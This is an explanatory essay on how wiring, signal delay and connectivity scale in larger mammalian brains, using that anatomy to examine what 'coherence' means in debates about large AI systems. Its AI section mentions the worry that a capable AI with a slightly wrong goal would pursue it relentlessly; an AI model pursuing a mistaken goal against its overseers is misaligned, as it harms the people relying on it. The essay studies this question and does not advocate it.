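# Wiring, delay and control in large brains, and what they imply for goal coherence in large AI systems

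## Large brains and three meanings of coherence

A mouse brain has a volume of about half a cubic centimetre and a human brain about 1,400, while an African elephant's brain weighs more than four and a half kilograms. A larger brain has more parts to connect, the parts lie further apart, and signals between them take longer to arrive. Biologists want to know how well a very large brain can still work as one unit. Artificial intelligence researchers have a related question, which is whether a very large artificial system would pursue one goal consistently. Both groups use the word "coherence", but it has at least three different meanings, and distinguishing them requires some anatomy.

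### Cells, fibres and tissue

The working unit of the brain is the neuron, a cell that receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them on through a fibre called the axon. *Brain Basics*, an introductory text from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, describes some axons that reach a neighbouring cell less than a hair's width away and others that run from the brain down the spinal cord. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator that lets signals travel faster and farther.

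Myelin also accounts for the two colours of brain tissue. Gray matter consists mostly of cell bodies and their local connections, few of which have myelin. White matter consists mostly of long-distance fibres, and their myelin makes it pale. The cerebral cortex is the folded gray layer on the surface of the brain's two large halves, or hemispheres, and it does most of the brain's information processing. White matter beneath the cortex connects its regions to one another. The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite side of the body, so the two need to coordinate. The cerebellum, a tightly wrinkled structure at the back of the brain below the hemispheres, coordinates movement and helps with learned skills such as playing the piano.

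### Two measures of size

Brains are easiest to compare by weight, but the number of neurons, though harder to measure, is often more informative because neurons do the processing. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* describes a common counting method. Researchers turn a piece of brain into an even suspension of loose cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and scale up to the full volume. They use a stain that marks most kinds of neuron to work out what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

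Counts of this kind give the usual figures for people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) reports that the brain weighs 1,400 grams on average and has 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of these, or 19 percent, are in the cortex, and most of the rest are in the cerebellum.

These neuron counts are less certain than their popularity suggests. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the figure of 86 billion comes from the brains of four men, a sample that places the average for men only somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. In that second sample, heavier brains did not reliably have more neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had about 72 billion, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had about 63 billion. Estimates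 for the cortex are just as uncertain, with averages in the studies that Pittella collects ranging from 10.2 to 21 billion.

Physical size and neuron number can rank species in opposite orders. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons. No single formula converts mass into neuron number for all mammals. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* explains that the relation differs between groups such as rodents and primates. Claims about "larger brains" therefore need to specify which measure they use. Both matter, because physical size determines how far signals have to travel and neuron number determines how many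 units there are to connect.

### How to read a scaling exponent

Comparisons across species usually take the form y = a·x^b, where x might be the volume of the whole brain, y the volume of its white matter, and b is the scaling exponent. When x grows tenfold, y grows by a factor of 10^b. If b = 1, y also grows tenfold. If b = 4/3, y grows about 21.5-fold, so if y is part of x, its share of the whole more than doubles. If b is between 0 and 1, the part still grows, but its share shrinks. The relation is a straight line with slope b on a graph with logarithmic axes, and researchers commonly estimate b from that slope.

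Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports that across monkeys, apes and humans, gray matter volume scales as brain volume to the power 0.985 and white matter volume to the power 1.241. A brain ten times larger within this group therefore tends to have 9.7 times the gray matter and 17.4 times the white matter.

The multiplier a cancels out of comparisons within one group of animals, but two groups with the same exponent can still differ several-fold at every size. Small errors in b also lead to larger errors over a wider range of sizes. A human brain has about 2,800 times the volume of a mouse brain, so exponents of 1.2 and 1.3 give answers that differ by more than a factor of two.

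### How diffusion MRI traces fibres, and where it goes wrong

Much of what researchers know about long-distance connections in living people comes from diffusion MRI, a form of brain scanning that is sensitive to the random motion of water. In 50 milliseconds a freely moving water molecule drifts some 10 to 20 micrometres, about the size of a cell. Inside a bundle of axons, it drifts more easily along the fibres than across them. The scanner measures this motion in at least six directions for each small block of tissue, and software estimates the direction in which water moves most freely. In a step called tractography, the software then draws a line from block to block along those directions and treats it as the probable course of a fibre tract. *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain* (Le Bihan, 2026) calls tractography "inferential, not photographic". One block is far larger than one axon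 and may contain several bundles that cross, fan out or merely touch. There, the line may stop and miss a real connection, or follow the wrong bundle and show a false one.

In *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017) measured both errors by simulating scans of a brain with 25 known bundles and inviting other laboratories to reconstruct them. Twenty groups submitted 96 reconstructions, which on average contained 21 of the 25 real bundles and 88 that did not exist. Forty-one of the false bundles appeared in most of the submissions, so agreement between laboratories is weak evidence that a bundle is real. Better scans would help less than one might hope. Even when the organisers gave the software the exact fibre directions, without noise, it still drew about 102 false bundles, because local directions do not determine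 which path leads out of a crossing. *Bridging Histology and Tractography*, which compares scans of the human frontal lobe with tracing studies in other primates, reports similar errors in real brains. Some bundles in the scans were implausible, and some well-documented connections were missing. Large tracts confirmed by dissection are well established, but arguments that depend on the number of small connections in a scan deserve much more suspicion.

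### Integration, unified control and goal coherence

Integration is the degree to which the parts of a system exchange information in time to use it. It fails, for example, if a car passenger's phone shows that a bridge ahead is closed, but the passenger doesn't look at it until after the last exit before the bridge. One person is steering and the destination has not changed. The only problem is that the driver did not get the information in time to use it.

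Unified control means that the parts of a system produce one compatible course of action at a time. A system can lack it even when its parts share information and a goal. For example, two friends carrying a sofa through a doorway may see each other, talk the whole way, and both want the sofa in the next room. If one tilts it left, the other tilts it right, and neither gives way, the sofa jams.

Goal coherence is behaviour over time that fits one stable set of goals. Suppose a man saves for a house all spring, spends the money on a motorcycle in June, and starts saving again in July with the same conviction. On any given day he knows his bank balance and does one thing at a time, but his behaviour over the year does not fit one stable set of goals. A change of plan alone is not enough to show incoherence. If he had lost his job in June and bought the motorcycle to work as a courier, a single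 set of goals might explain all of his behaviour. An observer needs a long stretch of behaviour and a fair knowledge of the circumstances before calling it incoherent.

Anatomy directly affects integration. The number of axons between two regions limits what one can send to the other, and the length and thickness of those axons largely determine the delay. In *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025) measured about 400,000 human fibres with an electron microscope and estimated how fast they conduct. At the median speed of the short fibres, a signal takes 14.8 milliseconds to travel the roughly four centimetres between the cortical areas for movement and touch.

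Unified control depends partly on wiring. Two hemispheres that run opposite sides of the body have to coordinate their actions, and a poor connection between them could make that harder. But compatibility also depends on which part gives way. The friends would have got the sofa through without saying anything more if they had agreed beforehand that the one in front decides.

Goal coherence is tied even less directly to anatomy. The man with the motorcycle had much the same axons in June as in May, and what he did that year also depended on what he had learned, what he remembered and what the dealer had on offer. A count of fibres therefore couldn't show how steady a person's goals are. Wiring may still matter indirectly, since whatever part of a brain holds a long-term plan has to influence the parts that choose the next action.

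### Control cost

The control cost of a system is the material, energy, time or lost capacity that it uses to keep its parts acting together. An office meeting, for example, takes an hour of everyone's time and displaces whatever they would have done in that hour.

Ruthig and colleagues measured nerve fibres in the brain, and their results show that faster fibres take more material. The typical fibre in the corpus callosum was 1.19 micrometres across, including its myelin, with an estimated speed of 3.4 metres per second. Short fibres just under the cortex were typically 0.94 micrometres across, with an estimated speed of 2.7 metres per second. The thicker fibre is about 26 percent faster, but its cross-sectional area is about 60 percent larger because area grows with the square of the diameter. It also uses more energy, even when it carries no signal.

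Only some of the resources a brain uses go to control. The human brain makes up 2 percent of body weight and, by Pittella's figures, uses 19 to 24 percent of the body's energy at rest. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* links a brain's energy use to its number of neurons, and those neurons would presumably need much of that energy even if every region worked alone. Nor does using many resources for control mean that control is poor, since a system may be well coordinated because it devotes so much to coordination.

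### Why the question comes up for AI

A long-standing worry about advanced AI is that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would pursue that goal relentlessly. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, observed in a blog essay that this worry depends on the system being consistent as well as capable. He argues from the premise that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal constrains behaviour very strongly, and he expects this constraint to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more intelligent and so more complex. He also ran a small survey, in which colleagues tended to rank the more intelligent animals, organisations and AI models as less coherent.

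The argument has a gap, because a more complex system may also be better at regulating itself. Sohl-Dickstein allows that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine and correct their own behaviour. He also concedes that a less coherent system could be more effective, since effectiveness is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. If capability triples while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the product still nearly doubles.

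Other researchers expect capable systems to become more consistent. One argument, made in the comments under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, is that solving a new and difficult problem takes a long series of steps that build on one another. A system that loses track partway cannot finish the series, and AI companies are training their systems to complete longer ones. Measurements so far have not settled the question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that the stated preferences of language models fit together better in larger models, whereas Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found no such improvement with size when they varied the options. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different quantity, the fraction of a model's error that comes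 from variation between attempts.

Some of the disagreement is about what "coherence" means. Sohl-Dickstein asked his raters, in a single question, how well an entity's behaviour fits "a single fixed utility function", meaning one unchanging scale for ranking outcomes, and how free it is of "self-undermining behavior". The first phrase describes goal coherence, but self-undermining behaviour can also come from parts that work against each other, which is a failure of unified control. A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that an agent might have very convoluted values and still have all its parts working together. One of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* agreed there that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what the team had measured.

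None of these AI measurements covers integration, the property that brain anatomy is most informative about. A delay between two brain regions is evidence about goals only if someone shows that late or missing signals change which goal a system acts on.

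## The volume of wiring in larger brains

White matter makes up a larger share of larger brains, as Hofman's exponents showed for monkeys, apes and humans. The explanation starts with the number of connections.

### Why neurons connect to a smaller share of a larger brain

*Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size* (Ringo, 1991) models how the connections between neurons change as a brain grows. Its central quantity is "percent connectedness", the fraction f of the brain's neurons with which any one neuron communicates directly. A brain of N neurons has about f·N connections per neuron and about f·N² in total.

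Suppose each neuron connects to a fraction f of the others, and f is 1 in 10,000. In a brain of 100 million neurons, each neuron then has 10,000 connections, for a trillion in total. If the brain grows to a billion neurons and f stays the same, each neuron needs 100,000 connections and the total reaches 100 trillion. A brain with ten times as many neurons therefore needs a hundred times as many connections. The fibres also have to be longer, because the neurons are spread through a larger volume.

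Braitenberg (2001), in *Brain Size and Number of Neurons*, calculated how much volume the extra length adds. He treated the brain as a mass of fibres, one for each connection, with a cross-section of one square micrometre and an average length of half the brain's width. Under these assumptions, volume grows with the cube of the number of neurons. If every neuron connected to every other, 10 billion neurons would fill 350 cubic kilometres, and the 10 million neurons of a mouse would fill 350 cubic metres. Only a tiny network could be fully connected, since a thousand neurons would take up about a third of a cubic millimetre. If each neuron connects to a smaller fraction f of the others, the volumes are smaller, but they still grow with the cube of the number of neurons as long as f stays constant.

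Ringo concluded that f has to fall as brains grow. Otherwise a large part of any increase in size would go into maintaining the connections, and the longer axons would slow the brain's computation. He added that larger brains may therefore tend to be more specialised.

f can fall without neurons losing connections. In the example above, f could fall to 1 in 100,000 while each neuron kept its 10,000 connections, and the total number of connections would then rise only tenfold. Volume would still rise faster than the number of neurons, because the fibres get longer. Braitenberg worked out a similar case, in which the length of fibre per neuron grows in proportion to the brain's width. Volume then grows as N to the power 3/2, so ten times the neurons need about 32 times the volume. This crude model gives a cube one centimetre wide for a rat's 100 million neurons and ten centimetres wide for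 the 10 billion of a large primate, both close to the real sizes. He compared the rule with five mammals, and only the human brain clearly had more neurons than it predicted.

Braitenberg also proposed a layout that would directly connect every part of the cortex to every other part with a manageable volume of fibre. It divides the N neurons into √N compartments of √N neurons each, and each neuron in a compartment sends one fibre to a different compartment. This links every pair of compartments with only about N long fibres. By his formula, 10 billion neurons would need about 350 cubic centimetres of fibre, compared with 350 cubic kilometres if every neuron were connected to every other. A compartment would be about a millimetre wide in humans, similar to the "columns" of cortical neurons that respond alike to a stimulus. The predicted volumes roughly matched the white matter of humans, monkeys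 and mice. He found this astonishing because real white matter runs in well-defined bundles that look nothing like a uniform all-to-all scheme.

### How far connectedness falls in real brains

Researchers can estimate f from the number of synapses, the contact points between neurons. A cubic millimetre of gray matter contains about the same number of synapses in small and large brains, so the total grows in proportion to gray matter volume. Dividing the total by the number of neurons gives the synapses per neuron, and dividing by the number of neurons again gives approximately f.

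Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, used data in which the density of neurons falls as gray matter volume to the power −1/3. The number of neurons then grows with exponent 2/3, synapses per neuron grow with exponent 1/3, and f falls with exponent −1/3. Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, assumed instead that the number of neurons keeps pace with the surface area of the cortex, and got an exponent of −0.8 for f. The human brain has about 615 times the volume of a rat's, so Karbowski's exponent makes f about 170 times lower in humans, whereas Changizi's makes it only about 8.5 times lower. The size of the fall depends almost entirely on how many neurons a given volume of gray matter contains.

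Changizi also showed why a large fall in f need not harm integration very much. If each neuron contacts k others, a signal can reach about k² neurons in two steps. In his data, k grows as gray matter volume to the power 1/3 and the number of neurons as the power 2/3, so k² grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A signal can therefore cross the cortex in about two steps in animals from mouse to whale, even though each neuron directly reaches a smaller share of it in larger brains. Connectivity also falls less between whole regions than between single neurons. Karbowski calculated that the chance of a link between two cortical areas falls only weakly with brain size, if at all.

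### A scaling law for white matter

White matter is easier to measure than f, and its volume shows how much space long-distance connections take up. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, derived a formula for this volume from the geometry of the cortex. Let G be the volume of gray matter, W the volume of white matter, S the surface area of the cortex, T its thickness and L the average length of a long fibre.

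The cortex is a sheet, so G = S·T. The derivation then needs two assumptions. One is that the cortex is uniform, in the sense that every square millimetre sends and receives long fibres with the same total cross-section. White matter volume is then proportional to S·L, or cross-section times length. The other is that the brain arranges its long fibres as compactly as possible, so that their average length grows only in proportion to the width of the gray matter, which means as G^(1/3). Replacing S with G/T gives

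W ∝ (G/T) · G^(1/3) = G^(4/3)/T.

If the cortex had the same thickness in all mammals, the exponent would be 4/3. But thickness grows roughly as G^0.10, which lowers the exponent by 0.10, to about 1.23.

The measured exponent was also 1.23, with a standard deviation of 0.01, across 59 species from shrews to elephants and whales. A brain with ten times as much gray matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter. According to *Beyond scaling*, a 2026 review, the volume of white matter is less than 7 percent that of gray matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals and nearly 80 percent in whales and elephants.

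This is an impressive match for such a short derivation, but most of the data points came from one animal each, and only four of the 59 species were rodents, against 26 primates. The evidence for compact wiring was also indirect, because Zhang and Sejnowski inferred the fibre lengths from other measurements. They found that gray matter volume grew as length to the power 3.3, whereas their assumption required 3. A more basic limit is that the data are consistent with minimal wiring but cannot show that it is an organising principle of brains, as the blog post *paper a day : power laws for white/gray matter ratios* (2006) pointed out.

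Later studies found similar but not identical exponents. *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) reports 1.28 for the cortex in 45 species. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* (Smaers, Schleicher and colleagues, 2010) reports 1.18 in 18 monkeys and apes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.30. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest of these samples, an existing database of MRI scans from 201 brains, and reports 1.16. The paper presents this as confirming the classic result, although 1.16 and 1.23 differ by more than the stated errors allow. Karbowski suggested that such differences come mostly from the choice of species. But all of these exponents are above 1, so white matter outgrows gray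 matter in every sample.

Bush and Allman found an exponent of only 1.13 for the cerebellum, clearly below the one for the cortex. Most of the cerebellum's volume consists of fibres that run a few millimetres in each direction, and Braitenberg notes that their length hardly changes between small and large brains. Connections that stay local therefore don't each need more wire as the brain grows.

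### Rodents and primates pay different prices

The volume of gray matter is an imperfect guide to how much wiring a brain needs, because a cubic centimetre of it contains many more neurons in some animals than in others. In *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) therefore compared white matter with the number of cortical neurons. They dissected the cortex of five rodents (mouse, rat, guinea pig, agouti and capybara) and used existing measurements from primates and a tree shrew. The text gives the number of primates as ten, but the data cover nine, none of them an ape or a human.

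White matter volume scales similarly with gray matter volume in the two groups, to the power 1.25 in rodents and 1.18 in primates. But white matter grows much faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. Neurons increase 22-fold and white matter 568-fold from mouse to capybara, while neurons increase 65-fold and white matter only 98-fold from tree shrew to baboon. One hemisphere of a capybara has about 153 million cortical neurons and 4,990 cubic millimetres of white matter. A hemisphere of Goeldi's monkey has more neurons, about 179 million, but only 1,410 cubic millimetres of white matter.

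The table gives the exponents that Ventura-Antunes and colleagues fitted or inferred, and the change each one implies for a tenfold increase in the number of cortical neurons.

| Quantity | Rodents: exponent | Rodents: change | Primates: exponent | Primates: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray matter volume | 1.587 | ×39 | 0.918 | ×8.3 |
| White matter volume | 2.009 | ×102 | 1.080 | ×12 |
| Non-neuronal cells in white matter | 1.691 | ×49 | 1.165 | ×15 |
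| Average fibre length | 0.701 | ×5.0 | 0.207 | ×1.6 |
| Average fibre cross-section | 0.318 | ×2.1 | about 0 | about the same |
| Connectivity fraction | about 0 | about the same | −0.159 | ×0.69 |

Larger rodents have longer and thicker fibres, and the same share of their cortical neurons sends an axon into the white matter as in smaller rodents. In larger primates, the fibres lengthen much less and stay about as thick, and a smaller share of cortical neurons sends an axon into the white matter. The researchers did not directly observe this share, called the connectivity fraction.

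The researchers used the number of non-neuronal cells in the white matter as a stand-in for total fibre length, because the number of cells that make myelin should match the length of axon they have to wrap. Dividing white matter volume by this number gives the relative average cross-section of a fibre. Every fibre that enters or leaves the white matter crosses its boundary with the gray matter, so the area of that boundary should be proportional to the number of fibres times their average cross-section. Dividing the area by the cross-section gives the relative number of fibres, and dividing again by the number of cortical neurons gives the relative connectivity fraction. This fraction scales with the number of cortical neurons, with an exponent of 1.308 − 0.318 − 1 = −0.010 for rodents and 0.873 − 0.032 − 1 = −0.159 for primates. The 0.032 is an earlier estimate of the exponent for fibre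 cross-section, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Each step adds uncertainty. The count includes every non-neuronal cell in the white matter, whether or not it makes myelin, and the rodent exponents come from one or two hemispheres from each of five species. The margin of error on the primate exponent is 0.137, nearly as large as the exponent itself, so the connectivity fraction could fall by as little as 5 percent or as much as half when the number of neurons grows tenfold. The large difference in white matter volume between rodents and primates is much better established than the fall in primate connectivity.

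The method also cannot give the share of neurons that send a long axon, only how that share changes. For humans, Neuroscience News' *Distant Regions of the Human Brain Are Wired Together* reported an estimate of almost 2.5 billion long-range axons in the cortex. Researchers obtained it by combining diffusion MRI with the density of axons in slices of the corpus callosum. With the usual figure of 16 billion cortical neurons, that would be roughly one long axon for every six neurons. The estimate depends on tractography, so it is best treated as an order of magnitude.

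The flat connectivity fraction in rodents is compatible with Ringo, because it measures something different from Ringo's f. A neuron counts towards the connectivity fraction if it sends an axon into the white matter, however few cells that axon reaches, while f is the share of other neurons that a neuron reaches. If synapse density is constant, the gray matter exponents in the table imply that f falls in both rodents and primates. In rodents, ten times the neurons come with 39 times the gray matter, so each neuron has 3.9 times as many synapses. It would need ten times as many to keep f constant, so f falls to about 39 percent of its earlier value. In primates, gray matter grows only 8.3-fold for the same increase in neurons, so synapses per neuron decline slightly and f falls to about 8 percent.

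By the same calculation, Changizi's two-step result holds for rodents, whose neurons gain synapses quickly enough in larger brains. Primate neurons gain none, so the share of the cortex that a signal can reach in two steps should shrink as the cortex grows. Primates save a great deal of white matter, but one drawback may be longer chains of neurons.

### Folding instead of minimal wiring

The rodent and primate figures also cast doubt on Zhang and Sejnowski's derivation. Their formula, 4/3 minus the exponent for thickness, should work within each group. In primates the cortex thickens slowly, and the formula gives 1.21, close to the measured 1.18. In rodents the cortex thickens much faster, so the formula gives 1.06, but the measured exponent is 1.25 and its confidence interval starts at 1.14. The assumption about fibre length fits neither group well, so the close match in primates is partly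 luck. The derivation assumes that length grows as gray matter volume to the power 0.33, but the estimates of Ventura-Antunes and colleagues imply about 0.44 in rodents and 0.23 in primates.

In *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019) compared several groups of mammals and rejected the law. They found that white matter volume does not grow with gray matter in the same way across these groups, and is not optimal for minimal wiring. They derived the ratio of white to gray matter from the way the cortex folds.

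Their account builds on an earlier finding about folding. The total surface area of the cortex, multiplied by the square root of its thickness, is proportional to its exposed surface area to the power 5/4. The exposed area is what a tight wrapping around the brain would touch, which excludes the surface hidden in the folds. Total area times thickness (T) equals gray matter volume (G), so total area times the square root of thickness equals G/√T. The exposed area depends mainly on the overall volume of the cortex, G + W, where W is white matter volume. The thickness and gray matter volume of a cortex are therefore enough to work out its overall volume, and subtracting the gray matter leaves the white. The calculation does not use the number of neurons. *Description of the koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) brain based on magnetic resonance images*, which applies these ideas to a marsupial, explains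 that the cortex takes the folded shape that is energetically most favourable, however many neurons it has.

One consequence is that if two animals have equal volumes of gray matter, the one with the thinner cortex should have more white matter. The agouti, a large rodent, and the galago, a small primate, have nearly equal gray matter volumes. The agouti's cortex is 1.9 millimetres thick, and it has 670 cubic millimetres of white matter per hemisphere. The galago's cortex is 1.5 millimetres thick, and it has 1,060 cubic millimetres per hemisphere. But Zhang and Sejnowski's formula also divides by thickness, so it predicts a difference in the same direction, and this pair isn't evidence for one account over the other.

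Some of the folding account's agreement with the data is automatic. Gray matter makes up most of the cortex's total volume, especially in small brains, so any function of gray matter volume will follow total volume fairly closely. The account also requires a separate rule for how cortical thickness changes within each group of mammals. The evidence against a single law relating white matter to gray matter is stronger than the evidence that folding explains the ratio.

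If Mota and colleagues are right, Ringo's argument still holds, because it depends on the number of possible connections and the space that fibres occupy, not on evolution having found the shortest wiring. The measurements of Ventura-Antunes and colleagues also hold (Mota and Ventura-Antunes worked on both papers). A rodent cortex with ten times the neurons still has about a hundred times the white matter, whatever the reason. But white matter volume would no longer be evidence for efficient wiring, and forecasts for a hypothetical giant brain could no longer rely on the exponent 1.23. The ratio of white to gray matter would also be a poor measure of connectedness, because the mechanics of folding could fix it while the number and thickness of the fibres varied.

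Fibre thickness does vary between species. *Functional trade offs in white matter axonal scaling* reports that from shrews to whales the white matter shifts from thin, unmyelinated axons to thick, myelinated ones, and that this shift can account for the growth of white matter in the cortex. On this view, some of the additional volume makes signals travel faster, and only the rest is needed to reach more distant places.

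Recent work mostly supports separate rules for separate groups. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports 3.2 billion neurons in a cortex of about two kilograms. For a cortex of that mass, the non-primate rule predicts 3.4 billion and the primate rule predicts 35.9 billion. *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (2025) uses the separate gray matter exponents for rodents and primates to estimate how many neurons are active at once, and finds that in both groups this number grows more slowly than the total number of neurons in the cortex. But *Beyond scaling* still takes the older view and presents 1.23 as an established law.

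It is less clear that wiring limits how large brains can become. In the largest mammals, brain mass is smaller than a simple power law of body mass predicts. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* tested whether energy demands or the changes in connectivity that come with size could explain this, and found no support for either explanation.

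## How connections are distributed in larger brains

To find out which regions the long connections join, researchers treat the brain as a network. They divide it into regions, trace the fibre bundles between them and record which pairs are linked. The volume of white matter does not provide this information.

### Measuring a small network

Imagine six regions, A to F. A, B and C all link to one another, and so do D, E and F. One more link, between C and D, joins the two triangles.

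The density of a network is the number of links divided by the number of possible links. Six regions form 15 pairs, and seven of those pairs are linked, so the density is 47 percent.

Path length is the smallest number of links a signal has to follow from one region to another, averaged over all pairs of regions. A signal from A reaches B over one link but needs three to reach E, through C and D. The average here is 1.8.

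A region's clustering is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. A's two neighbours, B and C, are linked, so A scores 1. C has three neighbours, and only one of the three pairs among them is linked, so C scores a third. The average for all six regions is 0.78.

A hub is a region that has unusually many links or lies on unusually many of the shortest paths. C and D are the hubs of this network because every path between the triangles runs through both. The triangles are modules, which are groups of regions linked more densely to each other than to the rest of the network.

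### Larger primate brains have sparser long links

Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain*, applied these measures to MRI scans of 14 primate species. The volume of the cerebrum (the brain without the cerebellum and brainstem) ranged from 2.6 cubic centimetres in the galago, a nocturnal African primate, to an average of 905 in humans, about 350 times as much. The researchers placed 50 evenly spaced regions on the cortex of each hemisphere and used tractography to find the links between regions in the same hemisphere.

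Connection density fell from 52 percent in the galago to between 31 and 37 percent in the great apes, including humans. The share of links longer than a fifth of the brain's front-to-back length also fell, from 63 percent in the galago to 40 percent in humans. That share was 71 percent in the night monkey and 59 percent in the chimpanzee, so most of the difference between galagos and humans appears only between chimpanzees and humans. Brain size accounted for about a third of the variation between species.

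Path length and clustering both rose with brain size. Sparse networks tend to have longer paths, so the researchers gave every species' network the same density. They then compared each network with 1,000 randomly rewired versions in which every region kept the same number of links. The increases therefore reflect how the links are arranged, not how many there are. The two hemispheres were also less alike in larger brains, with greater differences in link strength between each region and its mirror region on the other side.

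The sample is small. The gibbon had no diffusion scan, so the network measures cover 13 species, eight of them represented by a single brain. The humans, chimpanzees and macaques were scanned alive, but the small monkeys were scanned after death. The scans of the small monkeys also measured water motion in about twice as many directions, which might have revealed more links. The researchers checked that differences in resolution did not explain their results, but other differences between the scans are harder to rule out.

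Ardesch and colleagues' measurement of the corpus callosum is more reliable because it comes from ordinary structural scans rather than tractography. For each square centimetre of callosum, there are 90 square centimetres of cortex in the galago, 132 in the chimpanzee and 211 in humans. Across the 14 species, the callosum's cross-sectional area grows as cortical surface area to the power 0.88, so a cortex with ten times the surface has about 7.6 times the callosum. Dolphins are a more extreme case, with a very small callosum for their brain size. Hemispheres can still coordinate well with a relatively small callosum, because a task such as producing speech needs fewer fibres between them if one hemisphere takes it over. Ardesch and colleagues suggest that the shortage of long links encourages this kind of specialisation.

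They also describe the cortical surface as outpacing the white matter, meaning that white matter grows less than it would if the brain simply enlarged. If a brain kept its shape while its surface grew tenfold, its white matter would grow 32-fold, along with its total volume. Their exponent implies that in real primates it grows roughly 19-fold. White matter still rises from 37 percent of the cerebrum in the galago to 48 percent in humans. Each square centimetre of cortex has more white matter beneath it in a larger brain, but not enough to keep the same pattern of links over the longer distances.

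Tracer studies avoid the errors of tractography. Researchers inject a dye into one cortical area, and axons that end there carry it back to their cell bodies. The labelled cells show where the area's inputs come from. Horvát, Gămănuț and colleagues (2016) compared mice and macaques this way in *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout of the Cortical Network*. In both species, the number of axons falls exponentially with their length. The average axon is about 1.3 millimetres long in the mouse and a little over 5 in the macaque, a fourfold difference. But the average distance between two cortical areas is 4.5 millimetres in the mouse and 26.4 in the macaque, nearly a sixfold difference.

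The macaque's axons have therefore not lengthened enough to make up for its larger brain. The number of axons between two areas falls in proportion to e^(−d/p), where d is the distance between the areas and p is the average axon length. At the average distance, this factor is about 2.9 percent in the mouse and 0.7 percent in the macaque, so links across that distance, relative to the shortest ones, are about four times weaker in the macaque than in the mouse. *Principles of Network Architecture Emerging from Comparisons of the Cerebral Cortex* (Finlay, 2016) reports that axons from one point in the mouse cortex extend up to about 10 millimetres, far enough to reach any other part, while those in the macaque extend up to about 50 millimetres, which covers only about half of the cortex.

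Network density is almost the same in the mouse (68 percent) and the macaque (66 percent). Density counts every link equally, whether it is a few axons or a thick bundle. A larger brain can therefore keep most of its links while many of them become much weaker.

### Evidence that overall connectivity stays the same

In *Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class* (2020), Assaf, Bouznach and colleagues reconstructed the brain networks of 123 mammal species and found that overall connectivity and wiring cost were conserved, which seems to contradict the primate results. Species with fewer links between the hemispheres had better connections within them. Tel Aviv University's announcement of the study, *Global first at TAU* (2020), describes the same trade-off between individuals of one species and says that a message crosses the same number of synapses in every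 mammal's brain. The study used diffusion MRI, which can't detect synapses, so the number can only refer to steps between regions.

Wiring cost is conserved only as a normalised quantity, so a dolphin's brain can still contain more fibre than a mouse's. Path length also changes somewhat. *Connectome topology of mammalian brains and its relationship to taxonomy and phylogeny* (2023), which uses the same collection of scans, reports that average path length increases by about 40 percent over a 10,000-fold range of brain volume, a small increase for such a large range.

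Suarez, Yovel and colleagues, in *A connectomics-based taxonomy of mammals*, found more evidence of constancy in these scans when they compared 111 species from six orders of mammals, including rodents, bats and primates. The proportions of short, medium and long links were similar across the orders, as was the proportion of links between hemispheres. The orders differed mainly in local features, such as how many links individual regions had. Every species had a small-world network, which combines high clustering with short paths. But the study compared orders rather than brain sizes, so its averages could hide a trend with size within an order such as primates, which ranges from galagos to humans.

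### How the two sets of results fit together

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of species. A pattern among primates need not hold for all mammals, and Ardesch and colleagues warn against generalising from theirs. The studies also counted different links. Ardesch and colleagues measured path length within each hemisphere, whereas Assaf and colleagues included links between the hemispheres. *The relevance of heterotopic callosal fibers to interhemispheric connectivity of the mammalian brain* (2023) reports that callosal fibres, which connect the hemispheres, have an essential role in the whole network's global properties when they join non-matching regions.

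Puxeddu and colleagues tested for effects of brain volume in the same collection of scans that had suggested constancy. In larger brains, modules were denser and more compact, and the longest 5 percent of links more often joined different modules. How easily two regions could communicate also depended more on how physically close they were. Larger brains can therefore have a similar average path length to smaller ones even though their links are more local and their few very long links more often join different modules.

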